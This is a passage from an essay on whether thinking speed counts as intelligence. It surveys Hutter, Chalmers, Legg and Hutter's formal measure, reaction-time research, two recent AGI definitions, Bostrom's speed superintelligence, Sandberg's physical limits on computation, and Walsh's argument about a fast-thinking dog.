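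If only the world speeds up, she gets a thousand reports a day but still has to decide at her old pace. Hutter compares this to working with very slow colleagues who suddenly become quick. She has more information for each decision, so she can decide better if she can process it all. From her point of view, it makes no difference whether the world has become faster or she has become slower.

| What speeds up | What the mind inside experiences | What an onlooker with an ordinary clock sees |
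|---|---|---|
| Mind and world together | No change, unless it can see outside | The same events, but faster, until they are too fast to follow |
| Only the mind | More thought for each observation, less information for each hour of thought | Better-reasoned decisions in the same time |
| Only the world | More information for each decision, less thought for each piece of it | Decisions at the old pace, better informed if the mind can keep up |

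Extra computing power could also run more minds at the same speed. Hutter thinks a larger society would invent more in a year, as Solomonoff assumed, but its members would be no more intelligent individually. He is unsure whether the society as a whole would be more intelligent. An ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but he sees no clear sign that decisions improve as more people take part.

A computer working on problems in the ordinary world is like the sped-up investor, because the world around it keeps its own pace. Speed therefore matters more in Hutter's analysis than the case in which everything speeds up together might suggest. He writes that a faster agent makes more intelligent decisions, measured per hour of outside time. The gain disappears only if nothing outside the simulation counts.

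Hutter's article was one of 26 responses to Chalmers in the same journal. In a second article titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers agreed that a perfectly uniform speedup might be undetectable from inside, but he thought real speedups would be uneven. Some processes would keep their old speed, and the inhabitants could compare themselves with those. New ways of thinking, as opposed to faster ones, would be detectable either way. Chalmers also expected people outside to notice the effects of an explosion, even one confined to computers.

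### Tic-tac-toe and the faster of two programs

Hutter uses tic-tac-toe to show that some tasks leave no room for more intelligence. If both sides play correctly, the game always ends in a draw. A player who always makes a correct move cannot do better by thinking a million times faster. In a world that contained only tic-tac-toe, intelligence could not explode no matter how fast computers became.

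Chess also has a best strategy, which is to follow every possible line of play to the end of the game and work backwards. No computer could do this in practice, so a faster one, which searches further ahead, can keep getting closer to perfect play. But perfect play is still a ceiling. Suppose it has an intelligence of 1. A program that improves from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 makes smaller and smaller gains. On another scale, 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, the same program goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and its score grows without limit as it approaches perfect play. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, since the later versions play only slightly better than the earlier ones. Chalmers had noticed that for almost any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is another measure of the same machines on which it doesn't.

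The real world is far richer than chess, and nobody knows how far intelligence in it could exceed the human level. Hutter doubts that people are near the upper limit but cannot rule it out. He notes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and that dogs are more intelligent than worms and not just faster. So one mind can be far more intelligent than another without being faster. This is the converse of Vinge's point that a dog's mind could be far faster without becoming human.

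Hutter then asks whether, if two programs always give the same outputs for the same inputs, the faster one is more intelligent. He leaves the question open. The answer may depend on whether the timing of an output counts as part of the output. If it does, as in chess played with a clock, the two programs don't behave identically, so the question doesn't arise as Hutter puts it.

Chalmers gives an example that makes it harder to exclude speed from intelligence. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Five years contain about 158 million seconds, so this being would work about 158 million times as fast as the whole project. It might use only methods of thinking that the physicists at Los Alamos already knew. Chalmers still places it at least as far above people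 as people are above dogs. He uses the example to show that greater speed and more thinkers might be enough to produce something very close to superintelligence, even if people already think in nearly the best possible ways.

Chalmers recognised that the example conflicted with his earlier assumption that speed alone adds nothing to intelligence, and he agreed with Hutter that the boundary was hard to draw. He proposed separating improvements in speed from improvements in method, which he thought was possible reasonably often, and letting people stipulate which of them count as "intelligence". His 2010 article had already shown how to restate the argument for an explosion in terms of a specific ability, such as programming, so the argument can be made whichever definition people choose. Anyone estimating how much science machines will do in a year must take speed into account, whether or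 not it counts as intelligence.

### A measure without a clock

Legg and Hutter's formal measure leaves speed out completely. It scores an agent, meaning anything that receives observations and chooses actions, on how well it does across all the environments that a computer could simulate. An environment might be a maze, a card game or a market. After each action it returns a new observation and a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. The score is

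Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

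Suppose, for illustration, that only three environments existed, with programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that earned 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 in them would score

0.8/2 + 0.4/4 + 0.2/8 = 0.525.

A copy of this agent on a chip a thousand times faster would choose the same actions, earn the same rewards and also score 0.525. The formula counts turns, and the environment waits as long as the agent takes to choose each action. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, needs infinite computing power to choose its actions, so no physical machine could run it. A formula with any penalty for slowness would not rank it first.

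Legg and Hutter left time and other resources out of their definition of intelligence. They argued that if limits on computing are unavoidable, every real agent is already subject to them, so the definition need not mention them. If the limits could be lifted, they thought it would be odd to deny that the far more capable machines that resulted were intelligent. They added that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, no one would consider it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

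The rat example works better as an argument about brain size than about speed. A small brain does not by itself make a rat fail at anything, but a slow brain would make it fail whenever it had to act before something else happened. The formula can reflect this if the turns are short enough. If an environment moves on every hundredth of a second, and an agent that hasn't yet decided does nothing, then a slow machine and a fast one produce different sequences of actions and earn different rewards. How much speed matters then depends on the environment. But this works only if the agent being scored is the physical machine with its delays, and the formula is usually read as scoring the program.

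José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe wanted a practical test for animals and people as well as machines, so they had to decide how to treat time. Their proposal, *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010), still scores an agent across many environments but limits its real time in each. The test begins with easy environments and short trials and becomes harder as the agent succeeds. An examiner can stop at any moment and get an estimate, and the estimate improves the longer the test runs.

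Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also account for time when they rate environments. Legg and Hutter's K measures only the length of a program, so a short program counts as simple even if it takes a century to produce its next observation. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe used the mathematician Leonid Levin's version of complexity, which adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the length. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a complexity of 20 + 10 = 30, since 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. Slow environments therefore count for less, and a test can avoid them.

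If a test counts time, a machine that presses buttons at random a million times a second might collect a large total reward through activity alone. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore balanced the rewards so that random behaviour earns nothing on average, at any speed, and scored an agent on its average reward. A fast agent that learns still has an advantage, because it completes more rounds before time runs out and can apply what it learned in earlier rounds to later ones. The advantage would almost disappear in a game as simple as tic-tac-toe, because a slow agent would also have time to learn everything. This seems a sensible way to count speed, because speed raises an agent's score only if it leads to better choices.

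### Reaction times and intelligence in people

Another reason for psychologists to connect speed with intelligence is that the two tend to go together in people. *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed fifty years of research, covering 172 studies and 53,542 participants. People who did better on intelligence tests also tended to be faster on tests of mental speed, such as pressing a button as soon as a light comes on. For some measures, the relationship was stronger when the speeded task was more complex. In a sample this large, even a very weak correlation would be statistically significant, so significance alone does not show that speed matters much.

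A later study of 1,176 young adults is more informative about the size of the effect. In *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023) used data from the Human Connectome Project, an American study of brain connections. Participants took two quick, easy tests that depend on speed. They also worked through 24 increasingly hard puzzles, with no time limit, in which they had to find the rule behind a pattern. Schirner and colleagues calculated how strongly the results correlated with each other and with a measure of general intelligence based on many tests. A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated.

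| Measure | Correlation with general intelligence | Correlation with number of puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on a card-sorting test | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Speed on a pattern-comparison test | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Time taken per correctly solved puzzle | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The participants with higher scores were faster on the easy tests, but not by much. A correlation of 0.25 means that differences in speed account for about 6% of the differences in intelligence, and one of 0.43 for about 18%. The higher figure probably reflects mental flexibility as well as speed, because the card-sorting test makes people switch between rules. On the puzzles, higher scorers took longer over the answers they got right.

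Schirner and colleagues saw that this could be an artefact of the test, which ends after five wrong answers in a row. People who do well reach harder puzzles, which take everyone longer. The researchers therefore looked at each puzzle separately. People with higher intelligence gave correct answers faster on the first eight puzzles and more slowly on the other sixteen. This rules out the first explanation, but guessing may be another. The puzzles are multiple choice, so some people who got a hard one right may have guessed, which is quick. If weaker solvers guessed more often, that would make their correct answers faster.

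In the same data, time per correct puzzle had almost no relation to speed on either of the easy tests (0.03 and −0.04). So the people who took longer over the puzzles could react as quickly as anyone else on those tests, and they seem to have taken longer because there was more to work out.

To explain why slowness might help, Schirner and colleagues built computer models of the brains of 650 participants, each with 379 regions, and connected them to a simulated decision-making circuit. In models whose regions were less synchronised, the circuit tended to settle on an answer before it had gathered enough evidence. Greater synchrony made it slower and more accurate. A hard puzzle has to be broken into smaller ones, and a solver who settles on a rule before finishing those will often choose the wrong one. The models of people who had solved more puzzles took longer and made fewer mistakes,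 but the evidence is stronger for decision time than for accuracy. Of the 90 ways of attaching the circuit to a model brain, 57 showed a significant relationship between puzzle scores and decision time, and only 19 did for accuracy.

None of these correlations shows that speed makes people intelligent. Schirner and colleagues point to training studies in which people became faster at the tasks they practised without improving on others. If raw speed were the cause, they should have improved at everything that depends on it. Sheppard and Vernon found that shared genetic factors explain a substantial part of the correlation, which fits the idea that the same genes influence both speed and intelligence. General health could be another common cause. Schirner and colleagues cite research in which reaction time predicted death better than any other measured factor except smoking, and quick reactions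 themselves probably don't keep people alive. Attention may contribute too, since people who concentrate well will do better on tests of both speed and intelligence.

Even if speed makes some people more intelligent than others, it might not do the same for machines. The people in these studies all had brains with the same basic structure and neurons that fire at similar rates. Their differences in speed are tiny compared with the factor of millions between a neuron and a transistor. Chalmers warned in 2010 that abilities that go together in people may not go together in artificial systems, and they don't in a pocket calculator.

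### Two recent definitions of general AI

Researchers who want to say when a machine has reached human-level intelligence still have to decide whether speed counts. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), gave a definition in 1997 that required systems to rival or surpass the human brain in both complexity and speed. Two recent attempts to make AGI measurable both divide intelligence into ten abilities, but they disagree about whether speed is one of them.

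*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats speed as part of intelligence. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the breadth and quality of its thinking, and scores AI out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten abilities. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing the results of large numbers of human ability tests and looking for groups of scores that rise and fall together. Speed on simple tasks forms one such group, so the paper includes it. The abilities have equal weight because Hendrycks and colleagues want to reward breadth, though they acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable.

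The 10 points for speed come from ten tests worth one point each. A system has to read, write and do arithmetic quickly, find and compare items, react to a signal, choose between signals, notice small differences, judge which of two numbers is larger, and move a pointer. One sample task gives it 20 seconds to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and its successor GPT-5 both scored the same 3 points, for reading, writing and arithmetic, although the total score rose from 27 to 57.

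GPT-5 fails a test of reaction time even though it runs on chips that complete billions of cycles a second. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it often takes a long time to answer when it reasons at length before replying, and that it is slow with images and sound, which several of the tests require. GPT-4 could not handle images or sound at all, so its zeros reflect that inability as much as a lack of speed. The speed score therefore partly measures perception. Conversely, some of the points for other abilities depend on speed. Memory retrieval includes producing many ideas rapidly, and the marks for speech require a conversation without long delays.

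The scoring also limits what speed can contribute. GPT-5 can write far faster than any person, but it earns only one point for writing speed, the most the test allows. For Hendrycks and colleagues, a general intelligence, like a person, must have enough speed, and any more adds nothing. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part. On this view, a machine's huge advantage over people in some kinds of speed cannot make up for poor memory, and GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10 on storing new information.

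Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, leave speed out of their list of ten faculties. Their team at Google DeepMind included Shane Legg, whose 2007 measure also left it out. They think earlier attempts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, cover too little of human thinking and compare AI systems with people too weakly. Their list has eight basic faculties, including attention, learning and reasoning, and two that combine these, problem solving and social cognition. They propose testing AI systems and a representative sample of adults on the same tasks, and reporting the share of people each system outperforms on each faculty.

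They think speed matters, and they recommend measuring response speed in every area of thinking. A self-driving car that recognises a hazard too late has failed, even if it identifies the hazard correctly, and a program that fixes a bug in a minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. They chose not to make speed a faculty because it depends only partly on thinking. A good strategy or useful knowledge can shorten the work, but speed also depends on the hardware and the network connection, and a better connection does not make a system any better at thinking.

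This is a good reason to report speed separately, but a weaker reason to deny that it is part of intelligence. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including any tools and software that come with the model, and they accept that the intelligence they attribute to a model will then depend on what surrounds it. They compare this to saying that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. If a calculator can count as part of the system, it is hard to see why a chip can't. Their standard for choosing faculties also seems to fit speed. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, and a system that reacts too slowly to brake a car in time fails at one of them.

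The two approaches would describe the same machine differently. Under the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, a system that reasons, remembers and learns as well as an educated adult but needs a day for each reply would lose all 10 points for speed and some of those for conversation and fluency, so it could not reach 100 and would not be AGI. Burnell and colleagues could rate the same system equal to people in all ten faculties, if the tasks had no deadlines, and record its slowness separately. If new chips then cut the delay to a second, the system's score would rise under the first scheme, but its ratings in the ten faculties would not change under the second.

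## 2014 to 2018: Bostrom's case from hardware, and the limits physics sets

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom gave speed a category of its own, so he did not have to decide whether it is part of intelligence. He described three forms that a mind far above the human level might take, which Grace (2014) summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking, so it can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot.

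Bostrom's simplest example of the speed form is an emulation, or upload, running on fast hardware. He wrote that at 10,000 times human speed it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. That is about right, since eight hours multiplied by a million is 913 years. The outside world would seem almost frozen to such a mind. A cup falling off a table takes about 0.4 seconds to reach the floor, which would feel like more than an hour to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. Bostrom thought the mind might cope by living in a virtual world or by having a very small body.

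A collective superintelligence does best at work that can be split into parts, and it improves with more minds or better organisation. Grace suspects that a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective one can. A person who thinks and works ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side will find it only a little sooner than one. She considers the objection that groups combine different kinds of knowledge, and answers that one fast mind could try different approaches in turn. This assumes that the fast mind can think of those approaches, but a person with a blind spot may still have it after ten times as much thought.

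Readers who discussed her summary disagreed about how much extra minds contribute. One had counted the entries in four lists of important advances and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about the same factor. He blamed organisation, because scientists cannot read or even notice most of what other scientists produce. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, blamed the problems themselves. His first experiment had been simple, and each later one was much harder because the simple ones had already been done. The count does not show which explanation is right, since a list of important advances may include only so many per decade however many scientists there are. The difference matters for speed because one very fast scientist would avoid the trouble of keeping up with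 millions of colleagues, but would still have to do the harder experiments.

Bostrom also thought that each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually create the other two. The forms differ in direct reach, which is what a mind can do by itself, but he concluded that they have the same indirect reach, which is what a mind can do by first building something more capable. A fast emulation of a good computer scientist, for example, might spend a thousand years of its own time designing a mind of higher quality. The claim is plausible for a mind that starts at a high human level, and Vinge's sped-up dog shows why the starting level matters. It is also weak because it sets no time limit. By the same standard, people today already have the indirect reach of a superintelligence if they will ever build one.

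### Forty-five seconds on hardware

Bostrom's best-known statement of the case from hardware takes up 45 seconds of his 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (transcript on Amara). He said that a neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while transistors already ran at gigahertz speeds. Signals move along axons at 100 metres a second at most, but in a computer they can move at the speed of light. A brain has to fit inside a skull, whereas a computer can be the size of a warehouse or larger.

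The two ratios are easy to work out:

2,000,000,000 ticks a second ÷ 200 pulses a second = 10 million

300,000,000 metres a second ÷ 100 metres a second = 3 million

Grace reports the book's figure that signals travel about two million times faster in machines than in brains, which is about right for real wires. In a 2009 answer on the website Edge, Bostrom had given an artificial neuron a millionfold advantage over a biological one. A more exact figure would not help measure the speed of thought, because a clock tick does not correspond to a step of thought.

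Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had published a similar list in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). It included faster signals and a machine brain the size of a warehouse, along with advantages unrelated to speed, such as being easy to copy and edit. They also listed what they called serial depth, which Bostrom left out of his talk. They took up Feldman and Ballard's hundred-step argument and suggested that some kinds of thinking might go better with many more steps. This is a stronger case for fast hardware than the ratio of ten million, because a slow brain cannot quickly perform many steps in sequence, even with billions of neurons at work.

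### From fast parts to a "telescoping of the future"

Bostrom concluded from the ratios that the potential for superintelligence "lies dormant in matter", as the power of the atom did until 1945, not that computers think faster than people. He speaks of a "telescoping of the future" later in the talk, after supposing that scientists learn to build human-level AI, that an intelligence explosion carries it well past that level, and that the resulting machines are better than people at inventing things. The machines would also invent "on digital timescales", so cures for ageing, space colonisation, self-replicating nanobots and the copying of minds into computers might arrive quite rapidly. In an answer that the entrepreneur Vikas Shah published, Bostrom said that developments which once seemed millennia away could come soon after the transition to machine intelligence, because inventing them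 would take so much less time.

The comparison of hardware supports the beginning of this argument much better than the end.

| Step in the argument | What it requires | Support from the hardware comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Machines could process information much faster than brains | Faster parts and faster signals | Strong |
| A machine could think much faster than a person | Enough processors, and not too many successive steps per thought | Partial |
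| It could think as well as a person | Software that nobody had in 2015 | None |
| It could become much better than people at inventing | Gains in ability that lead to further gains | None, though speed would shorten each round |
| Distant technologies could arrive soon | Inventing that consists mostly of thinking | None |

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) had much earlier put the computing done by a whole brain at roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second, by multiplying a hundred billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal. Moravec, who worked from the computing needed to do the retina's job, arrived at 10¹⁴. A two-gigahertz processor that completes one operation per tick performs 2 × 10⁹ operations a second, so an emulation at ordinary human speed would need between 50,000 and 50 million of them. An emulation a million times as fast would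 need a million times as much computing every second.

Bostrom expected engineers to reach the human level by connecting large numbers of "moderately fast processors", since the brain's work is highly parallel. That plan relies on throughput. Because processors run at gigahertz speeds and neurons at 200 hertz, one processor can do the work of many neurons, or the whole system can run faster than a brain, but the same clock cycles can't be used for both.

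Software is the larger gap in the argument, and Bostrom acknowledged it. His 1998 paper has a section on software, which begins by stating that superintelligence needs software as well as hardware. In the Edge answer he wrote that better designs and learning methods, though harder to predict, might matter more than processing power. He told the TED audience that the cortex still had "algorithmic tricks" that nobody knew how to match in machines. He had also surveyed AI experts, whose median estimate for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040 or 2050. Listeners could easily confuse human-level AI with superintelligence. *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015), a short notice of the talk, gave 2040 or 2050 as the date for superintelligence, although the experts were asked about human-level AI.

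James Fodor, in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, complains that Bostrom uses several different conceptions of intelligence in the book. One is the ability to do most or all of the intellectual tasks that people can do, and another is a quantity measurable along a single line. The talk has such a line, running from a mouse through a chimpanzee and a village idiot to the physicist Ed Witten. A village idiot who thinks a million times faster than Witten would presumably be a speed superintelligence on Bostrom's definition, but is hard to place on that line. Even if machines can be much faster than brains, which Fodor's complaint does not affect, whether they will then be better inventors depends on which kind of superintelligence they are.

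### A machine too big for its own clock

The talk presents the size of a warehouse and the speed of a transistor as advantages of machines, but a machine cannot benefit fully from both. Light needs a third of a microsecond (a millionth of a second) to cross a 100-metre building. At two gigahertz a tick lasts half a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so about 670 ticks pass during the crossing, and as many again before an answer comes back. A processor at one end therefore cannot use a new result from a processor at the other end until more than 600 ticks later, and no improvement in electronics will change that.

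In 2018 Anders Sandberg gave the general rule in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*. If all parts of a machine are to affect one another within a time t, no two of them can be farther apart than light travels in t. That distance is about 30 centimetres for one nanosecond and 15 centimetres for one cycle at two gigahertz, roughly the length of a brain. A larger machine can still act as a unit, but less often. The table shows the highest possible rate, assuming each joint step lasts as long as light takes to cross the machine.

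| Width of machine | Ticks at 2 gigahertz while light crosses it | Joint steps a second, at most | Compared with a neuron at 200 hertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 centimetres | 1 | 2 billion | 10 million times |
| 10 metres | 67 | 30 million | 150,000 times |
| 100 metres | 670 | 3 million | 15,000 times |
| 1,500 kilometres | 10 million | 200 | Equal |

A warehouse-sized machine could thus take steps as a whole thousands of times as often as a neuron fires, which is still a great advantage. But the ratio of ten million applies only to a machine about as small as a brain. A pulse on one of the brain's fastest axons crosses 15 centimetres in 1.5 milliseconds, while a neuron that fires 200 times a second waits 5 milliseconds between pulses, so a signal from the far side of the brain can arrive before the neuron fires again. Relative to the speed of each system's own parts, a signal takes about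 two thousand times as long to cross the warehouse as to cross the brain.

Size therefore mainly increases throughput. Processors in a warehouse can do an enormous amount of work in parallel if they rarely need to communicate. In Bostrom's terms, a large building full of fast processors is better suited to a collective superintelligence than to a speed superintelligence. Sandberg compares the problem to that of an empire, which cannot hold a province if rebels can dig in before news of the revolt gets out and an army arrives. Emperors dealt with this by giving local governors the power to act. A fast, widely spread machine would have a similar reason to let its parts make their own decisions, and they might then disagree.

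*machine learning futures 6* (2016), a blog post in reply to Bostrom's book, makes almost the opposite assumption about computers. It attributes much of human intelligence to how little of their thinking people can communicate, whereas computers can share results about as fast as they compute them. It argues that if emotional intelligence grew out of that limit, a machine without the limit might never match people's emotional intelligence, and so would not outperform them in everything. The contrast with people is fair, since speech carries very little information, but it gets weaker as machines grow and speed up. Sandberg notes that the capacity of internet connections had been growing by about 50% a year, slightly more slowly than computing power, so computers can produce data faster than they can send it. The delay in sending data also cannot shrink much, even though capacity can still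 grow.

### How fast a switch can be

Switches, unlike signals, are still far from their limit. Sandberg starts with the most extreme case. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any physical system to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from the one before. For a system with average energy E, this time is

t = πħ / 2E,

where ħ is a constant of nature, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. More energy allows faster change. If a computer with a mass of one kilogram could put all of its mass to use as energy, E would be 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and t would be 1.8 × 10⁻⁵¹ seconds. That allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, a figure that the physicist Seth Lloyd published in 2000. Such a computer would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang, so the figure is of no use to engineers.

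For ordinary matter, the limit comes from the bonds between atoms. Above about 10¹⁵ changes a second, each change involves more energy than a bond can withstand, and the device starts to break up. Single electronic and optical switches already work in about a trillionth of a second, which is about a thousand times slower than the limit. Complete processors are slower still, and Sandberg estimates that current computers are about a hundred thousand times slower than the limit.

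Here too, a faster machine has to be smaller if a signal is to cross it in one tick. At 10¹⁵ ticks a second, light covers only 300 nanometres per tick, a few hundred times less than the width of a hair. Sandberg expects that the densest practical memory would hold about one bit per atom. A ball of diamond 300 nanometres across contains some 2.5 billion atoms, so it would store 2.5 billion bits. A brain has up to a million billion connections, and a memory with just one bit for each of them would be 400,000 times too big for the ball. It would still be only about 22 thousandths of a millimetre across, and light could cross it 14 trillion times a second, nearly 7,000 times the rate of a two-gigahertz clock. So physics does not rule out a machine with a brain's worth of memory and joint steps much faster than today's processors take. Present machines are so large because nobody can pack parts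 anywhere near as tightly, or carry away the heat if they did.

Sandberg also fitted curves to historical data on the number of operations per second that a dollar buys. Even with curves that must eventually level off, his median estimate was a further improvement of about twenty orders of magnitude, and he gave a 95% probability that the improvement would be at least a factor of 100,000. The median deserves little trust, because data from the steep part of such a curve contain almost no information about where it will flatten. It is also an estimate of computing power per dollar, which can improve without any single step getting faster. If ordinary matter allows switching speed to improve by five orders of magnitude, the other fifteen would have to come from cheaper hardware and more of it running in parallel.

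### Work that will not split

More hardware shortens a job only as far as the job can be divided. Sandberg describes the limit by comparing the total amount of work with the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. A single processor needs 1,023 additions to add up 1,024 numbers. With 512 processors, each can add one pair, then half of them can add the results in pairs, and so on for ten rounds. Those ten rounds are the critical path, so adding more processors would not shorten the job further. To predict the motion of three stars that pull on one another, a computer has to work out their positions at one moment before the next, so nearly all of the work lies on the critical path.

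Most jobs combine steps that can run at the same time with steps that must follow one another. Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours, 5 of them spent on steps that must run in sequence. With 100 processors, the other steps take 57 minutes and the whole job takes just under six hours. With 10,000 processors, the job still takes slightly more than five hours, and no number of processors can make it more than twenty times as fast. This limit is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. A processor twice as fast would also halve the five hours of sequential work, which adding processors cannot do. This is the best reason to treat Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence as different.

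A better method can also shorten a job, by removing steps. Sandberg's example is the fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into its frequencies. For a signal with N samples, earlier methods took roughly N² operations, while the fast Fourier transform takes about N × log N. For a million samples, this reduces the count from a trillion to about 20 million, a factor of 50,000, on the same hardware. Sandberg cites research by Grace in which better methods often contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. Nobody can say how much methods will improve, since predicting a new method is often as hard as finding it. A slower machine with a better method may therefore finish before a faster one.

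### A slow world around a fast machine

A machine that deals with the physical world also has to wait for information. Sandberg points out that the world is dim and noisy to a fast sensor. If a camera receives a million photons (particles of light) a second and takes a thousand readings a second, it catches about a thousand photons per reading, and random variation changes the count by only about 3%. If it takes a million readings a second, it catches one photon per reading on average, and more than a third of the readings contain none. Because faster readings don't collect more light, the machine needs much brighter surroundings or a far larger lens to see well at that speed.

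Acting on the world takes time too. If a motor is L metres away, signals travel at v metres a second and the clock ticks f times a second, a command and the report that it has arrived take 2Lf/v ticks. For a motor one metre away and signals at the speed of light, this is about 13 ticks at two gigahertz. But if an arm needs a tenth of a second to move, 200 million ticks pass before it finishes. A mind that ran 10,000 times as fast as a person's would experience that tenth of a second as nearly 17 minutes. A device's response time is roughly proportional to its size, so Sandberg expects fast computing to help small systems in bright, busy surroundings more than large ones that depend on faint signals. This fits Bostrom's suggestion that a very fast mind would prefer a tiny body.

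Even when software controls no machinery, people may limit how quickly its faults can be found. A fault that appears once in a thousand hours of use takes about a thousand hours of use to find. If the program runs by itself, a faster computer can complete those hours sooner, or its makers can give it to more testers. But if the fault appears only when people use the program normally, their speed limits the search, and they become what Sandberg calls the critical path.

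In some cases a faster decision is better. Japan's earthquake warning system detects the first tremors and stops trains before the strong shaking reaches them. This works only because detection, transmission and response together take less time than the shaking takes to arrive. A helmsman must react quickly to hold a boat steady, because one who reacts too late turns the rudder too far and the boat swings from side to side. Sandberg writes that in such cases a system can go from useless to reliable once it becomes fast enough.

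After that, more speed may bring very little. An airbag's control unit has to decide within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, and electronics could already do this in the early 1970s. According to Sandberg, faster electronics have since mostly made the decision more sophisticated. A unit that decided in a microsecond would have almost no measurements to use, and might deploy the airbag when the car hit a pothole.

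Sandberg concludes that the limit on how fast a machine can decide may often be how much uncertainty its users will accept. Computing used to be the slow part of many decisions. When it becomes nearly instant, the machine must either wait for more evidence or act on less, and competition can push it towards acting on less. Sandberg gives an example of how trading programs can misread news. In October 2013 the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War, which had begun forty years earlier, and oil prices jumped. A program that had stopped to check would have traded too late, and once prices were moving, knowing that the news was old was no longer enough to decide whether to buy.

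## 2016 to 2026: the fast-thinking dog, and what more thinking buys

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) turned Vernor Vinge's sped-up dog into an argument against the singularity. Toby Walsh expected machines to become more intelligent than people within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow. People who expect such growth often point to the speed of silicon. Walsh replied that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker: "Sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems."

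Walsh granted that faster computers had helped AI, because they let programs learn sooner and from more data. But people also need years of experience and training to become intelligent, and he thought it far from clear that a higher clock rate could replace those years. In an extract from his later book *2062* on Scroll.in, he says that the faster dog still can't talk or write a sonnet, because it has no complex language, and that it still dreams of squirrels and sticks, only more quickly. People spend years training their intuitions and learning to apply ideas from old situations to new ones.

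Walsh concluded that faster computers won't be more intelligent either. That follows only if computers, like the dog, are stuck with the abilities they already have.

### Replies to the dog

In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replied that almost any system works better with more memory, a faster processor or a quicker network connection. He counted this as a gain in intelligence because most intelligence tests have a time limit, so a faster test-taker would score higher. That is true of people who run out of time, but a dog would get no more answers right even if it had a year to take the test.

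Yampolskiy also conceded that a system does not become better at improving itself by buying more memory. To do that, he wrote, it would have to invent a faster kind of memory or find new algorithms. He therefore defended speed as useful but did not claim that speed alone would set off an intelligence explosion.

He thought nobody knew what a fast-thinking dog could do. Animals have learned to use sign language and do simple arithmetic, and some people who are missing most of their brain have nearly normal abilities, so brains may be more adaptable than they seem. With thousands of years of training, a dog might play a decent game of chess. He considered Walsh's argument speculation because nobody had yet simulated a dog's brain and tried it.

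His other example, Intel's 286 processor from the 1980s, is better. The 286 is too slow to recognise speech while someone is talking, but a fast enough 286 could do it. It can run any program that fits in its memory, so once somebody has written speech-recognition software for it, speed decides whether the words appear in time. A dog can't be given a chess program to run. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern imagines an ant with billions of years to live and galaxies full of notebooks, which could perhaps come to understand human civilisation. But the understanding would be more in the notebooks than in the ant, and somebody would first have to set the ant up to use them well.

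*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds two replies. The first is that a machine might form more powerful mental representations than people do. It might well, but that would be an advantage in quality, which Walsh never denied was possible. The second reply, that engineers might copy a human brain into a computer, is stronger because the sped-up mind would then be a person's and could play chess from the start.

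### When more steps help

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a point similar to Walsh's in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, where he wrote that a faster computer running a bad algorithm only gets the wrong answer sooner.

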